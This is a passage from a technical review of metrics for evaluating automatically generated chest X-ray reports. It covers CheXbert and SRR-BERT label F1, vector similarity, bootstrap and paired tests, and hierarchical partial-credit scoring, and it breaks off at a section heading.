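Some papers use CheXbert for a score that isn't an F1 at all. CheXbert vector similarity turns each report into a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Sources disagree about what the vectors in "CheXbert vector similarity" contain. *Semantic Textual Similarity Assessment in Chest X-ray Reports* (2024) credits the score to Endo and colleagues' 2021 report generator, CXR-RePaiR, and describes it as a comparison of extracted labels. But Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, define it as the cosine similarity between CheXbert's embeddings, the vectors that the network computes internally. Xu and colleagues define it the same way. The RadEval code also uses embeddings. Its embedding function returns the one vector that summarizes the whole report, before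 the 14 output layers turn it into labels. The term now normally refers to the embedding version, though the label version is also in some use.

The two versions behave quite differently. With label vectors made of zeros and ones, the formula reduces to

similarity = TP / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall),

so the score is a close relative of F1. If the reference has four conditions and the generated report has just one of them, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. F1 is 0.40 and the similarity is 0.50.

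The 768 numbers in an embedding have no individual meaning. CheXbert derives its labels from them, so they must contain the label information, but they can also reflect wording that has no effect on any label. Two reports with identical labels can therefore have a similarity below 1, and a similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of the findings match.

*CURE* uses a third version, which splits both reports into sentences, computes an embedding for each sentence, and averages the cosine similarities of corresponding sentences. If "corresponding" means the same position in the report, just reordering the sentences would lower the score. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) uses another score with a confusingly similar name, which takes its embeddings from a different network, CXR-BERT. None of these scores are comparable with each other.

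### The same generators on two test sets

Even with every setting fixed, a label score depends on the patients. Xu and colleagues ran six report generators from 2024 and 2025 on several public test sets. These are the approximate ranges of their scores for findings sections, out of 100:

| Score | MIMIC-CXR (2,347 studies) | ReXGradient-160K (10,000 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| F1-CheXbert, 5 labels | 53–62 | under 17 |
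| F1-CheXbert, 14 labels | 45–55 | 5–21 |
| F1-SRR-BERT | 43–50 | 40–46 |

The generators' ranking also changes between datasets. The generator released with CheXpert Plus has the second-lowest five-label score on MIMIC-CXR, about 54, but the highest on ReXGradient, about 17.

Other scores in the same benchmark don't collapse outside the hospital whose reports most of the generators learned from. GREEN, which uses a language model to find errors in the generated report, rose from 28 to about 45 for the generator Libra-7B. Some of the drop may well be real, but it doesn't by itself show that the generators fail outside that hospital.

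A more likely explanation for much of the drop is that ReXGradient contains more normal studies. This is an inference, because Xu and colleagues don't give the share of normal studies in either test set, but a difference in that share could have a large effect. For example, if a generator reports 70% of effusions and wrongly reports one in 10% of patients without any, its F1 is 0.76 when 40% of patients have an effusion, 0.39 when 5% do, and 0.21 when 2% do. The generator's error rates are the same in all three cases, but F1 falls because there are more patients without effusions to produce false positives and fewer with them to produce true positives.

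This doesn't fully explain the 14-label scores, which should benefit from No Finding. Suppose 800 of 1,000 studies are normal, and the generator has 720 true positives, 40 false positives and 80 false negatives for No Finding, an F1 of 0.92. On the other 13 labels, it has an F1 of only 0.15 each, with 40 true positives, 250 false positives and 200 false negatives in total. The micro average over all 14 labels would still be 0.73, far above anything in the table. The macro average would be 0.21, because it counts No Finding as just one label of 14.

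If most ReXGradient studies are normal, the published 14-label scores look more like macro averages than micro averages. Xu and colleagues don't state which they used. Alternatively, the labeler may have failed to label many normal reports as normal, or the test set may have too few normal studies for this explanation to hold.

Averaging may also explain why F1-SRR-BERT changes so little. RadEval's code weights each label's F1 by its support and includes No Finding, so this easy label gets much of the weight on a mostly normal test set.

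Another feature of the code could have a similar effect. It labels each sentence separately and gives the report every label that any of its sentences received. If SRR-BERT labels a sentence like "No pneumothorax" as No Finding, the whole report gets that label, even if other sentences describe disease. Most reports contain at least one normal sentence, so the generated and reference reports would nearly always match on No Finding. It is uncertain whether this happened in the benchmark, because the posted code may differ from the version used to produce the table.

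The table is weak evidence that SRR-BERT's more specific labels make a score more robust. A fairer comparison would use the same average for both labelers, once with No Finding and once without. Until someone does this, it's unwise to compare label scores between test sets. Within one test set, also reporting the score for abnormal studies alone would show how much the normal ones contribute.

### Confidence intervals and paired tests

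A test set is a sample of patients, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Evaluators usually estimate this variation with the bootstrap. They draw studies at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recompute the score. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Evaluators must recompute F1 from each new sample because a micro or macro F1 isn't an average of scores for single reports.

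When patients have several studies each, it is better to draw patients and take all their studies. CheXpert Plus has almost three studies per patient, and a patient's studies often resemble each other, so drawing them separately would make the confidence interval too narrow.

For the three-label example above, the 95% interval for the micro average is roughly 0.57 to 0.74 if all errors are treated as independent. The macro average is harder to estimate because only two studies have a pneumothorax, and about 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither. In those samples, the macro average depends partly on the rule for undefined values.

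Two generators can differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap. Both are scored on the same studies, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Suppose their labels differ for only 12 studies, and the first generator is better on 11 of them. If the generators were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time, however wide the separate intervals are.

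A paired test uses this information. The one in RadEval is called approximate randomization:

1. Compute the difference between the two generators' scores.
2. For each study, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two generated reports.
3. Recompute both scores and their difference.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the original one.

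If the generators are equally good, it shouldn't matter whose report is whose, so differences as large as the original should turn up often.

The p-value depends on both the number of studies and the number of repetitions. An example in RadEval's documentation compares generators on five reports with 50 repetitions and prints a p-value of 0.0000 for one score. But five pairs of reports can be swapped in only 32 ways, including swapping none, which gives the original difference, so an exact p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03. In the documentation for a newer release, Xu and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions. An evaluator can keep the p-value above zero by adding one to both the number of repetitions and the number of differences at least as large as the original.

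Comparing six generators in pairs takes 15 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 there is a good chance that at least one pair will look different by luck. The evaluator should choose the main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold. These tests also account only for the uncertainty from which patients were chosen, not for the labeler's errors.

### What to report with a score

RadEval prints a "signature" with each test result so that others can repeat it. In the documentation's example, the one for CheXbert records the name of the score, the type of test, the 50 repetitions and the random seed. It doesn't record that the score was a macro average over five labels. Someone who wants to reproduce or compare a label score needs to know:

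- the labeler and its exact version, and whether the same labeler processed both sets of reports;
- the test set, its version, which studies the evaluator excluded, and the number of studies and patients;
- the section of the report, such as findings or impression;
- what "uncertain" and "not mentioned" count as;
- the name of every label, including whether No Finding is one of them;
- the type of average, and whether it runs over labels or over reports;
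- the rule for labels or reports without a positive case;
- precision, recall, F1 and the number of positive references for each label;
- the share of reference reports with no abnormal label;
- the confidence interval, with the number of bootstrap samples and whether they consist of studies or patients;
- for a comparison, the difference between the generators, its interval and the paired test;
- for vector similarity, whether the vectors are labels or embeddings, and whether they represent whole reports or sentences.

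Most details of how the score was computed fit in a sentence or two under the results table, such as "Micro F1 over 14 CheXbert labels including No Finding, with uncertain counted as present and blank as absent, on the findings sections of 2,347 MIMIC-CXR test studies; 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples of patients." Results for individual labels can go in an appendix.

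## Labelers with many specific labels

An endotracheal tube carries air from a ventilator into the windpipe. If the tube slides too far down, usually into the right main bronchus, it may supply only one lung, and someone has to pull it back. CheXbert has only 14 labels, and it marks Support Devices as present whether a report describes a misplaced tube or a well-placed one. So if the radiologist found a misplaced tube and the generated report describes it as well positioned, the label still counts as a true positive.

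The 14 labels also have a single entry for pleural effusion, which covers both simple and loculated effusions. A loculated effusion sits in closed-off pockets. It is harder to drain than a simple effusion, in which the fluid moves freely, and may be a sign of infection. A longer label set can separate the two, but it leaves fewer cases per label and requires the labeler to make finer distinctions.

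### An early set of 457 labels

In *Chest X-ray Report Generation through Fine-Grained Label Learning* (2020), Syeda-Mahmood, Wong and colleagues built each label from a core finding, whether it was present or absent, and any modifiers in the text, such as side, location, size or severity. Four clinicians had compiled a vocabulary of more than 11,000 terms for 78 core findings. The team's program extracted 102,135 labels from 232,964 reports. Most were far too rare to train on, so the team kept the 457 that had at least 100 images each.

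The extraction worked well. Clinicians checked 5,245 labels from 2,964 reports and counted 168 false findings, mostly misread negations, and 60 errors in the modifiers. Predicting the labels from images was harder. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, averaged 0.805 for the core findings and 0.729 for the detailed labels.

Syeda-Mahmood and colleagues used the labels to retrieve and edit old reports for new images, not to score reports. A more recent benchmark, *S-RRG-Bench* (2025), avoids the large number of combinations by scoring the disease first, then its severity, probability and location separately.

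### How SRR-BERT learned its labels

SRR-BERT has a shorter list of 55 labels, and its developers intended it for scoring from the start. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with the F1-SRR-BERT score, which can use either the 55 leaf labels or 25 broader upper labels. Huang and colleagues reported this score alongside F1-CheXbert in November 2026.

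The list includes several things that CheXbert can't output, such as free gas under the diaphragm, a hernia, a pacemaker, and four kinds of badly placed tube or line. Labeling enough text by hand for 55 conditions would have taken years, so Delbrouck and colleagues had language models do nearly all of it:

1. GPT-4 rewrote reports from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus in a standard layout, with short bullet points under headings such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular". This produced 409,927 impressions and 184,542 findings sections, according to Stanford AIMI, the Stanford center that released the data.
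2. Three GPT models labeled about 1.5 million sentences from these reports. The team kept a label if at least two of the three agreed on it.
3. The team trained CXR-BERT, a Microsoft version of BERT for biomedical and radiology text, on 1.2 million of the sentences. It set aside 150,417 for validation and as many for testing.
4. Five radiologists reviewed the labels of a separate test set of 1,609 sentences.

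The vote in step 2 removes errors that only one model makes. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But three models from one company probably misread some of the same phrases, and voting can't remove those errors.

Delbrouck and colleagues trained four versions of SRR-BERT, with leaf or upper labels and with or without a status. Stanford AIMI shows what each one outputs for a sentence about a patchy consolidation behind the left side of the heart, which the radiologist thought might be atelectasis or the start of airspace disease:

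| Version | Labels | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 55 | Atelectasis; Air space opacity–multifocal |
| Upper | 25 | Consolidation; Air space opacity |
| Leaf with status | 163 | Atelectasis (Uncertain); Air space opacity–multifocal (Uncertain) |
| Upper with status | 73 | Consolidation (Uncertain); Air space opacity (Uncertain) |

The leaf versions output "multifocal" although the sentence describes a single area behind the heart. The leaf list has no label for an ordinary air space opacity, so these versions use the nearest label. A more specific label set can therefore add details that the report doesn't contain.

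The versions of SRR-BERT that include status have three labels for each of 54 conditions, plus No Finding, and make a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. Unlike CheXbert, they can therefore output both "Edema (Present)" and "Edema (Uncertain)" for the same sentence, so an evaluator needs a rule for such cases.

### What the extra detail costs

On the 1,609 reviewed sentences, Delbrouck and colleagues report a micro F1 of about 0.84 for both the leaf and upper labels. A few common labels dominate the micro average, so these similar scores are weak evidence that the extra detail doesn't reduce performance. In the larger test set, No Finding, Atelectasis, Simple pleural effusion, Pneumonia and Edema make up two thirds of all assigned labels.

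The macro average shows the drawback of using many specific labels. The table compares results on the radiologist-reviewed sentences with results on the 150,417 test sentences that only GPT models had labeled. The results on the GPT-labeled sentences come from the model cards, the documentation that Stanford AIMI published with the leaf labeler, the upper labeler and the leaf labeler with statuses.

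| Version | Macro F1, reviewed labels | Macro F1, GPT labels |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, 25 labels | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Leaf, 55 labels | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Leaf with status, 163 labels | 0.28 | 0.62 |

The upper labels score slightly lower than the leaf labels on the GPT-labeled sentences only because two of the 25 upper labels have no cases in those sentences and count as zero. Without those two, the rest average 0.89.

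Labels with no cases in the reviewed test set may also be much of the reason the score is only 0.28. The larger test set is about 93 times the size of the reviewed one. If both have the same mix of sentences, 79 of the 163 labels would be expected to have less than one case each in the reviewed set. If all 79 had no cases and were scored as zero, even a perfect labeler would score only about 0.52.

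That explains much less of the gap for the 55 leaf labels. Only six are that rare, and setting their F1 scores to zero would lower the macro F1 on GPT labels from 0.83 to about 0.75, still well above 0.55. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the radiologists' corrections, though labels with few cases also add a lot of random variation.

### Why some labels fail

SRR-BERT can do well on rare labels and poorly on more common ones. On the GPT-labeled sentences, its F1 is 0.86 for Tension pneumothorax, with 84 cases, and 0.83 for Cavitating masses, with 55. Suboptimal central line has 393 cases, but its F1 is only 0.30 because SRR-BERT finds just one in five of them. On the reviewed sentences, the F1 for that label is 0.19.

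A sample of the labeled sentences on Hugging Face suggests that this is because radiologists often state where a line ends without saying that the position is wrong, so whoever labels the sentence has to know the anatomy. One sentence describes a line that enters through the left side of the neck and ends in the right brachiocephalic vein. The line should normally continue into the superior vena cava, so it is arguably misplaced, but the sentence is labeled No Finding.

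The labels for other devices are inconsistent too. One sentence about a well-placed PICC line (a long catheter inserted through the arm) gets the PICC line label, but a sentence about another line in the same position gets No Finding. A sentence about an intra-aortic balloon pump in a stable position also gets No Finding, although the list has a label for that pump. One sentence about a well-placed breathing tube gets "Suboptimal endotracheal tube (Absent)", and another gets No Finding.

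Merging labels helps when the labeler confuses two related conditions, but not when the training data are unclear about whether to label a sentence at all. The upper version combines all 11 device labels into one, Support Devices, and still has an F1 of only 0.72 for it with 9,181 cases, compared with 0.98 for Pleural Effusion and 0.89 for Fracture.

No Finding is also broader here than its name suggests. In the Hugging Face sample, it covers a previous removal of part of the lung, severe degeneration of the shoulder and a ventriculoperitoneal shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain), none of which is on the list. A reference that describes the shoulder degeneration can therefore match the generated sentence "Lungs are clear" on No Finding.

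### What happens to "no pneumothorax"

The status-free versions might seem to list only the conditions that a report states are there. The case counts in the model cards point to something else:

| Leaf label | Present | Uncertain | Absent | Sum | Cases in the version without status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 2,616 | 542 | 2,188 | 5,346 | 5,336 |
| Acute rib fracture | 968 | 255 | 765 | 1,988 | 1,988 |
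| Edema | 5,563 | 3,348 | 1,138 | 10,049 | 10,049 |

If Delbrouck and colleagues had dropped the absent labels, the last column would be much smaller. If they had turned them into No Finding, that label would have gained cases, but it has 59,962 in both versions. They apparently just removed the status, so that "Simple pneumothorax (Absent)" became "Simple pneumothorax". (The missing ten cases could be sentences that report a pneumothorax on one side and rule it out on the other, which would leave only one label.)

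About 41% of the sentences that count as positive for Simple pneumothorax in the status-free version therefore deny it. But many other denials are labeled No Finding. In the Hugging Face sample, "No pleural effusion or gross consolidation" gets No Finding, while "No evidence of pulmonary nodules or masses" gets an absent label for each condition. So the status-free labeler may label "no pneumothorax" as either No Finding or Simple pneumothorax.

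In the second case, a generated report of a pneumothorax would match a reference that rules it out. Word-overlap scores were unsuitable for the same reason. The labeler's task is also harder, because it has to learn which denials the GPT models happened to label as absent. Its F1 for "Simple pneumothorax" is 0.89, compared with 0.98 for "Simple pneumothorax (Present)" in the version with statuses.

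The status-free leaf version had 6,435 downloads in one month, so the problem could affect quite a few published scores. The RadEval toolkit loads the version with statuses. Huang and colleagues say their score covers 55 labels, which fits the status-free version, but they may have counted conditions without their statuses.

A safer choice is to run the leaf version with statuses and discard the absent labels before computing F1. Otherwise, the score would depend partly on which negative findings the generator happens to mention. Discarding the absent labels also removes the least reliable group, since the average F1 on GPT labels across the 54 conditions is about 0.80 for present, 0.63 for uncertain and 0.42 for absent. The evaluator can keep the uncertain labels separate, count them as present or discard them too.

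How to treat uncertain labels matters more here than for CheXbert's list as a whole. Of the 2,566 sentences labeled Aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), 2,437 are marked uncertain and only 87 are marked present. Discarding uncertain labels would nearly eliminate aspiration from the score.

### Sentences and whole reports

Delbrouck and colleagues also compared SRR-BERT with CheXbert. The two have different label sets, so the team mapped the labels onto each other. With the leaf mapping, the F1 scores were:

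| Text | SRR-BERT | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Full reports | 0.58 | 0.62 |

SRR-BERT is far ahead on single sentences but slightly behind on full reports, where it finds only about half of the labels it should (recall 0.48).

One likely reason is that SRR-BERT was trained on single sentences. A whole report may contain ten or more statements, and the model has to represent them all in one pass. Truncation could also be a problem, since Stanford AIMI's example code cuts the input off after 128 tokens, while CheXbert's limit is 512. If the team used the same setting for full reports, SRR-BERT would not have processed the end of the longer ones.

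An evaluator should therefore split each report into sentences, label them separately and combine the results. The details of this matter:

- The splitter has to recognize decimals. If it cuts at every period, "tip 3.8 cm above the carina" becomes two fragments.
- A heading may need to stay with its text. "Normal" under the heading "Pleura" means little by itself.
- No Finding should survive only if no sentence has a disease or device label that counts as positive.
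- The evaluator should split the generated and reference reports in the same way.

Splitting reports into sentences can also cause errors, because some sentences depend on the one before. For example, "It has since resolved" doesn't name a condition, so a labeler that processes it alone can't identify what resolved. A useful check is to hand-label about 100 reports and compare the accuracy of SRR-BERT on split reports with that of CheXbert on whole ones, since those are the kinds of text they were trained on.

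### How much to trust the comparison

SRR-BERT's lead on single sentences is probably overstated. The radiologists labeled the 1,609 sentences by editing labels that GPT models had already filled in, and people who check a plausible answer tend to leave it alone. Some GPT errors that SRR-BERT had learned may therefore have stayed in the test set and counted as correct, an advantage CheXbert didn't have.

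The sentences are also GPT-4 rewrites, shorter and more uniform than what radiologists write. This suits a labeler trained on 1.2 million such sentences, but F1 will probably be lower than 0.84 when the references are ordinary free text.

The many-to-many mapping between the label sets adds another uncertainty. In SRR-BERT's tree, pneumonia is a kind of consolidation, which is a kind of lung opacity, so one leaf label could correspond to three CheXpert labels. Lung Opacity could correspond to any of 11 leaves. Some cases have no good counterpart. SRR-BERT's arm and rib fracture labels cover only acute fractures, so an old rib fracture may get no label, although CheXpert's Fracture label includes it. CheXbert labels a well-placed central line as Support Devices, while SRR-BERT usually labels it as No Finding. Some apparent errors by either labeler may therefore be differences in definition.

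The paper's text and table give different figures for the comparison with CheXbert; the figures above are from the table. Delbrouck and colleagues also report an exact-match rate (the share of sentences whose labels all match) of 0.72, but their count of 1,339 matches in 1,609 sentences gives 0.83. Either the rate or the count could be wrong.

SRR-BERT still has some use despite these problems. It covers conditions that CheXbert has no labels for, and in a test by Xu and colleagues, its score tracked radiologists' counts of significant errors better than F1-CheXbert did. But the evidence doesn't support treating it as a more accurate replacement for CheXbert on whole, free-text reports.

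### Choosing the number of labels

The right number of labels depends on the test set as much as on the labeler. A label is worth scoring separately only if enough reference reports are positive for it. Suppose a generator finds 70% of the cases of some condition. The uncertainty around that recall depends on how many cases there were:

| Positive references | 95% confidence interval for a recall of 0.70 |
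|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

With 10 cases, the result hardly distinguishes a poor generator from a very good one. Thirty cases is a reasonable minimum for publishing a label's own F1, though any cutoff is a judgment call. Comparing two similar generators requires more cases.

Many of SRR-BERT's leaf labels won't reach 30 cases in an ordinary test set. "Tension pneumothorax (Present)" occurs in 39 of the 150,417 GPT-labeled test sentences. If each report has ten sentences and no two of the 39 are from the same report, about one report in 390 has the label. The 2,347 findings sections in the MIMIC-CXR test set would then contain about six cases. A label that applies to 0.5% of studies needs 6,000 studies to reach 30 cases.

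To choose the label set, an evaluator can start with the leaf labels and count the reference reports that are positive for each. The evaluator should count reports rather than sentences, because one report can mention the same effusion three times. Labels with enough cases stay as they are. The others can be merged with related labels, as long as the merged group is still clinically meaningful. If a merged group is still too small, it is better to leave it out of the average and publish its raw counts.

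Suppose the references contain 150 simple effusions, 12 loculated effusions, 40 simple pneumothoraces and 2 tension pneumothoraces, all in different reports. Merging the subtypes gives one effusion label with 162 cases and one pneumothorax label with 42. The generator could then describe every loculated effusion as simple without lowering its score, so someone should read those 12 reference reports alongside the generated ones. The same applies to the two tension pneumothoraces, which are emergencies. Gu and colleagues' expert needed three minutes per report, so reading both reports in all 14 pairs would take about 84 minutes.

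Even when the references contain enough cases, the labeler may miss most of them. If the references had 100 badly placed central lines, SRR-BERT would probably label only about 20, based on its recall on the GPT-labeled sentences. That undercount would make the label look too rare to keep. For a condition this important, the evaluator can search the references for every mention of a central line and have a radiologist label those sentences by hand.

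## Scoring with a hierarchy of labels

To merge rare labels into broader groups, an evaluator has to know which labels belong together. Some label sets define these groups with a tree that places each specific condition under a broader one. A tree also allows partial credit, so mistaking a loculated effusion for a simple one can lower the score less than mistaking it for a broken rib. This seems fairer than all-or-nothing matching, but the credit depends heavily on where the developers placed each label.

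### Two sets of trees

*PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) sorts the labels of a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays into three trees. One has 174 findings that a radiologist can assert from the image alone, such as a fracture. Another has 19 differential diagnoses, such as pneumonia, which a radiologist can usually only suggest without the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. The last has 104 locations in the body. The team built the trees to make it easier to find images and choose training classes, not to score reports.

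SRR-BERT has a single tree, which a radiologist checked. Its top level consists of No Finding and seven groups, such as Lung Finding and Support Devices. This is the pleural branch:

- Pleural Finding
  - Pneumothorax
    - Simple pneumothorax
    - Loculated pneumothorax
    - Tension pneumothorax
  - Pleural Thickening
    - Pleural Effusion
      - Simple pleural effusion
      - Loculated pleural effusion
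    - Pleural scarring
  - Hydropneumothorax
  - Pleural Other

Some branches are much deeper than others. Emphysema is directly under Lung Finding, but the path to Pneumonia runs through Lung Finding, Lung Opacity, Air space opacity, Focal air space opacity and Consolidation. The printed tree has 54 leaves, although SRR-BERT has 55 leaf labels. The missing label is apparently Lung Lesion, which is on the list that the GPT models chose from. Anyone who computes a score from the tree has to decide where to put that label.

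A tree allows only one parent per label, but some conditions belong under more than one. A hydropneumothorax, for example, is air and fluid together in the pleural space, so it is both a pneumothorax and an effusion. Bustos and colleagues list it under both, and its 29 studies count toward both totals. In *Holistic and Comprehensive Annotation of Clinically Significant Findings on Diverse CT Images* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2019), "lung nodule" belongs under both "lung" and "nodule", so the paper uses a directed graph, in which a label can have several parents.

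### Leaf and upper scores

F1-SRR-BERT uses the tree only to define its leaf and upper label sets. Delbrouck and colleagues compute an ordinary F1 over each set, without partial credit. If the reference has a loculated effusion and the generated report has a simple one, the leaf labels don't match, but the upper labels do because both are Pleural Effusion.

An upper label is the group directly above a leaf. Since the branches differ in depth, some upper labels are far broader than others, and some contain others. Emphysema and swollen lymph nodes at the root of the lung have little in common, but they match at the upper level because both are directly under Lung Finding. Pneumonia and a perihilar opacity (a whitish area near the root of the lung) don't match because their upper labels are Consolidation and Focal air space opacity, even though Consolidation is under Focal air space opacity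 in the tree.

The leaf and upper versions of SRR-BERT are also separately trained models, so the leaf version might output Pneumonia for a sentence where the upper version doesn't output its parent, Consolidation. An evaluator can avoid this by running only the leaf version and looking up each label's parent. The resulting upper score wouldn't be strictly comparable with published ones.

### Hierarchical precision and recall

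The usual way to give partial credit comes from genetics. In *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili wanted to score programs that assign articles to classes in the Gene Ontology, a large hierarchy of gene functions. They were not satisfied with counting the steps between the predicted and the correct class, because two neighboring classes are two steps apart at any depth, and they considered a mix-up at the top of the hierarchy far more serious than one ten levels down.

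Their solution was to add all of a label's ancestors to the label before comparing. For study i, let Rᵢ be the reference labels together with all their ancestors, and let Gᵢ be the same for the generated report. Then

hierarchical precision hP = Σᵢ |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σᵢ |Gᵢ|

hierarchical recall hR = Σᵢ |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

hierarchical F1 = 2 × hP × hR / (hP + hR)

where |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| is the number of labels that the two sets share. The formulas also work when a label has several parents, since each ancestor enters the set once.

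Suppose the reference report has a loculated pleural effusion. Its label set, including ancestors, is Loculated pleural effusion, Pleural Effusion, Pleural Thickening and Pleural Finding. If the generated report has pleural scarring instead, its set is Pleural scarring, Pleural Thickening and Pleural Finding. The sets share two labels, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. The table compares this with two other mistakes.

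| Generated label | Size of its set | Shared with reference | Leaf F1 | Upper F1 | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pleural effusion | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pleural scarring | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

These sets leave out the root, the point above all the top-level groups. Every label has the root as an ancestor, so including it would give any answer some credit. The score for tension pneumothorax would rise from 0.29 to 0.44, and even an enlarged heart would score 0.25.

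The formulas sum over all studies, so they give a micro average. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) instead computes a score for each text and averages those scores. The name "hierarchical F1", like "F1", therefore doesn't identify the calculation on its own.

### Credit and harm to the patient

Hierarchical F1 depends on how much of the path two labels share, and that overlap has no fixed relation to how dangerous it is to confuse them. The table shows examples from SRR-BERT's tree, with a variant explained below used in the last column.

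| Reference | Generated | Hierarchical F1 | Lowest-common-ancestor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Atelectasis | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Loculated pleural effusion | Simple pleural effusion | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | Perihilar airspace opacity | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Tension pneumothorax | Simple pneumothorax | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Emphysema | Hilar lymphadenopathy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A tension pneumothorax can kill within minutes, so calling it a simple pneumothorax in a generated report is a dangerous mistake. That mistake still gets two thirds of the credit, more than confusing emphysema with swollen lymph nodes does. Confusing pneumonia with atelectasis gets the most credit, mainly because the developers divided lung opacities into so many levels.

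A label's depth in the hierarchy also affects how much it counts in the pooled score. Missing an isolated pneumonia produces six false negatives, one for the label and five for its ancestors, while missing a badly placed breathing tube produces two. Correctly recognizing a normal study adds only one true positive, because No Finding has no ancestors once the root is removed.

Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, also objected that adding all ancestors penalizes errors on deep labels too much. They instead add ancestors only up to the lowest one the two labels share. For pneumonia and atelectasis this is Consolidation, so each set has two labels, with one in common. Any two leaves with the same parent then score 0.50 at any depth. This removes the advantage of deep branches, but describing a tension pneumothorax as simple still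 gets the same credit as a much less dangerous mix-up.

Ancestor sets can also hide omissions. If the reference has both pneumonia and atelectasis and the generated report has only pneumonia, ordinary F1 is 0.67. Hierarchical F1 is 0.92, because pneumonia supplies all five ancestors of the missing atelectasis. *CoPHE* (2021), a score for medical codes, prevents this by counting how many labels each report has under each ancestor. Here the reference has two labels under each of the five ancestors, such as Consolidation, and the generated report has one, so F1 is again 0.67.

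Other scores set the amount of credit directly. *DALPHIN* (2026), a pathology benchmark in which AI systems name a tissue, gives 0.75 for an answer one step from the correct one in a tree of tissues, 0.5 for two steps and 0 for more. This is easier to explain than ancestor sets, but it still measures only distance. *RadSEM* (2026), which compares radiology reports finding by finding, gives a broad description less credit than an equivalent one, and gives that credit only if the two findings are clinically compatible. That seems closer to what an evaluator wants, but a person or a system has to judge compatibility for each pair.

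### Disputable placements

Above, pleural scarring scored 0.57 only because SRR-BERT's tree puts effusion under Pleural Thickening. That is debatable, since an effusion is fluid and a thickened pleura is tissue. In Bustos and colleagues' tree, a loculated effusion and a pleural thickening share no ancestor below the root, so the credit would be 0.

Placing atelectasis under Consolidation is also disputable, since collapsed lung isn't the same as filled air spaces. The two can look alike on an X-ray, which may be why the developers grouped them. PadChest's tree of diagnoses puts atelectasis outside consolidation and pneumonia. With that tree, confusing pneumonia with atelectasis would score 0 instead of 0.83.

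Placing a label poorly in the tree can also lower a correct report's score. Suppose the reference report uses the term "hydropneumothorax" and the generated report describes the same finding as a pneumothorax with a pleural effusion. In SRR-BERT's tree, if the pneumothorax and the effusion are both labeled as simple, the reference set has two labels and the generated set has six. They share only Pleural Finding, so F1 is 0.25. In PadChest's tree, both generated labels are parents of hydropneumothorax, and F1 is 0.80.

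A larger medical vocabulary wouldn't necessarily help. In *Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) found that the Unified Medical Language System, a very large network of medical terms, divides some diseases much more finely than others, so the number of steps between two terms rarely has a consistent meaning. They also tested several ways of finding similar reports by using the retrieved studies to train an image classifier. Path distance, which counts the steps between terms, gave the worst classifier, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.613, compared with 0.741 for their best method, which compares sets of terms. This is evidence against counting steps in a huge, unevenly detailed network, but only weak evidence about a tree of 55 labels.

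An evaluator who uses hierarchical F1 should publish the tree with the score, and ideally recompute the score after moving the disputed labels. If moving effusion out from under Pleural Thickening changes which of two generators scores higher, the comparison isn't reliable.

### Vague reports

Ancestor credit can reward a generator for leaving out detail. If a labeler could output the inner groups of the tree, a report that said only "pleural effusion" would score 0.86 against a loculated effusion, while a report that wrongly called the effusion simple would score 0.75. The higher score is arguably right, because the vague report contains nothing false. But "pleural abnormality" would score 0.40, although it would hardly help the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

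Some variants give even more credit for vague predictions. Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe one that doesn't penalize most of the levels between a vague prediction and the correct label, and they warn that it favors systems that stop early in the tree. With this variant's label sets, "pleural abnormality" would have an F1 of 0.67.

SRR-BERT's leaf version can't output "pleural effusion" without a subtype, so it probably labels such text as a simple effusion. In the earlier example of 150 simple and 12 loculated effusions, a generator that called them all simple would have a hierarchical F1 of 0.98 but a recall of 0 for the loculated label. Hierarchical F1 should therefore always appear beside the leaf results.

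Partial credit can also change how systems rank. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 language models for five possible diagnoses in each of 730 synthetic patient cases and scored the answers using the hierarchy of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. MediPhi, a model trained on medical text, ranked 20th by how often the correct diagnosis was among its five, but second by hierarchical F1. They attribute the difference to diagnoses that were wrong but in the right area of medicine.

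That may be part of the reason, but the ordinary score also checks for a single diagnosis and ignores the other four, while hierarchical F1 compares the whole list. The hierarchical scores were also close together, from 0.29 to 0.37, so small differences could move a model many places in the ranking. Computing ordinary F1 over the same lists would have isolated the effect of the tree.

### Results by organ

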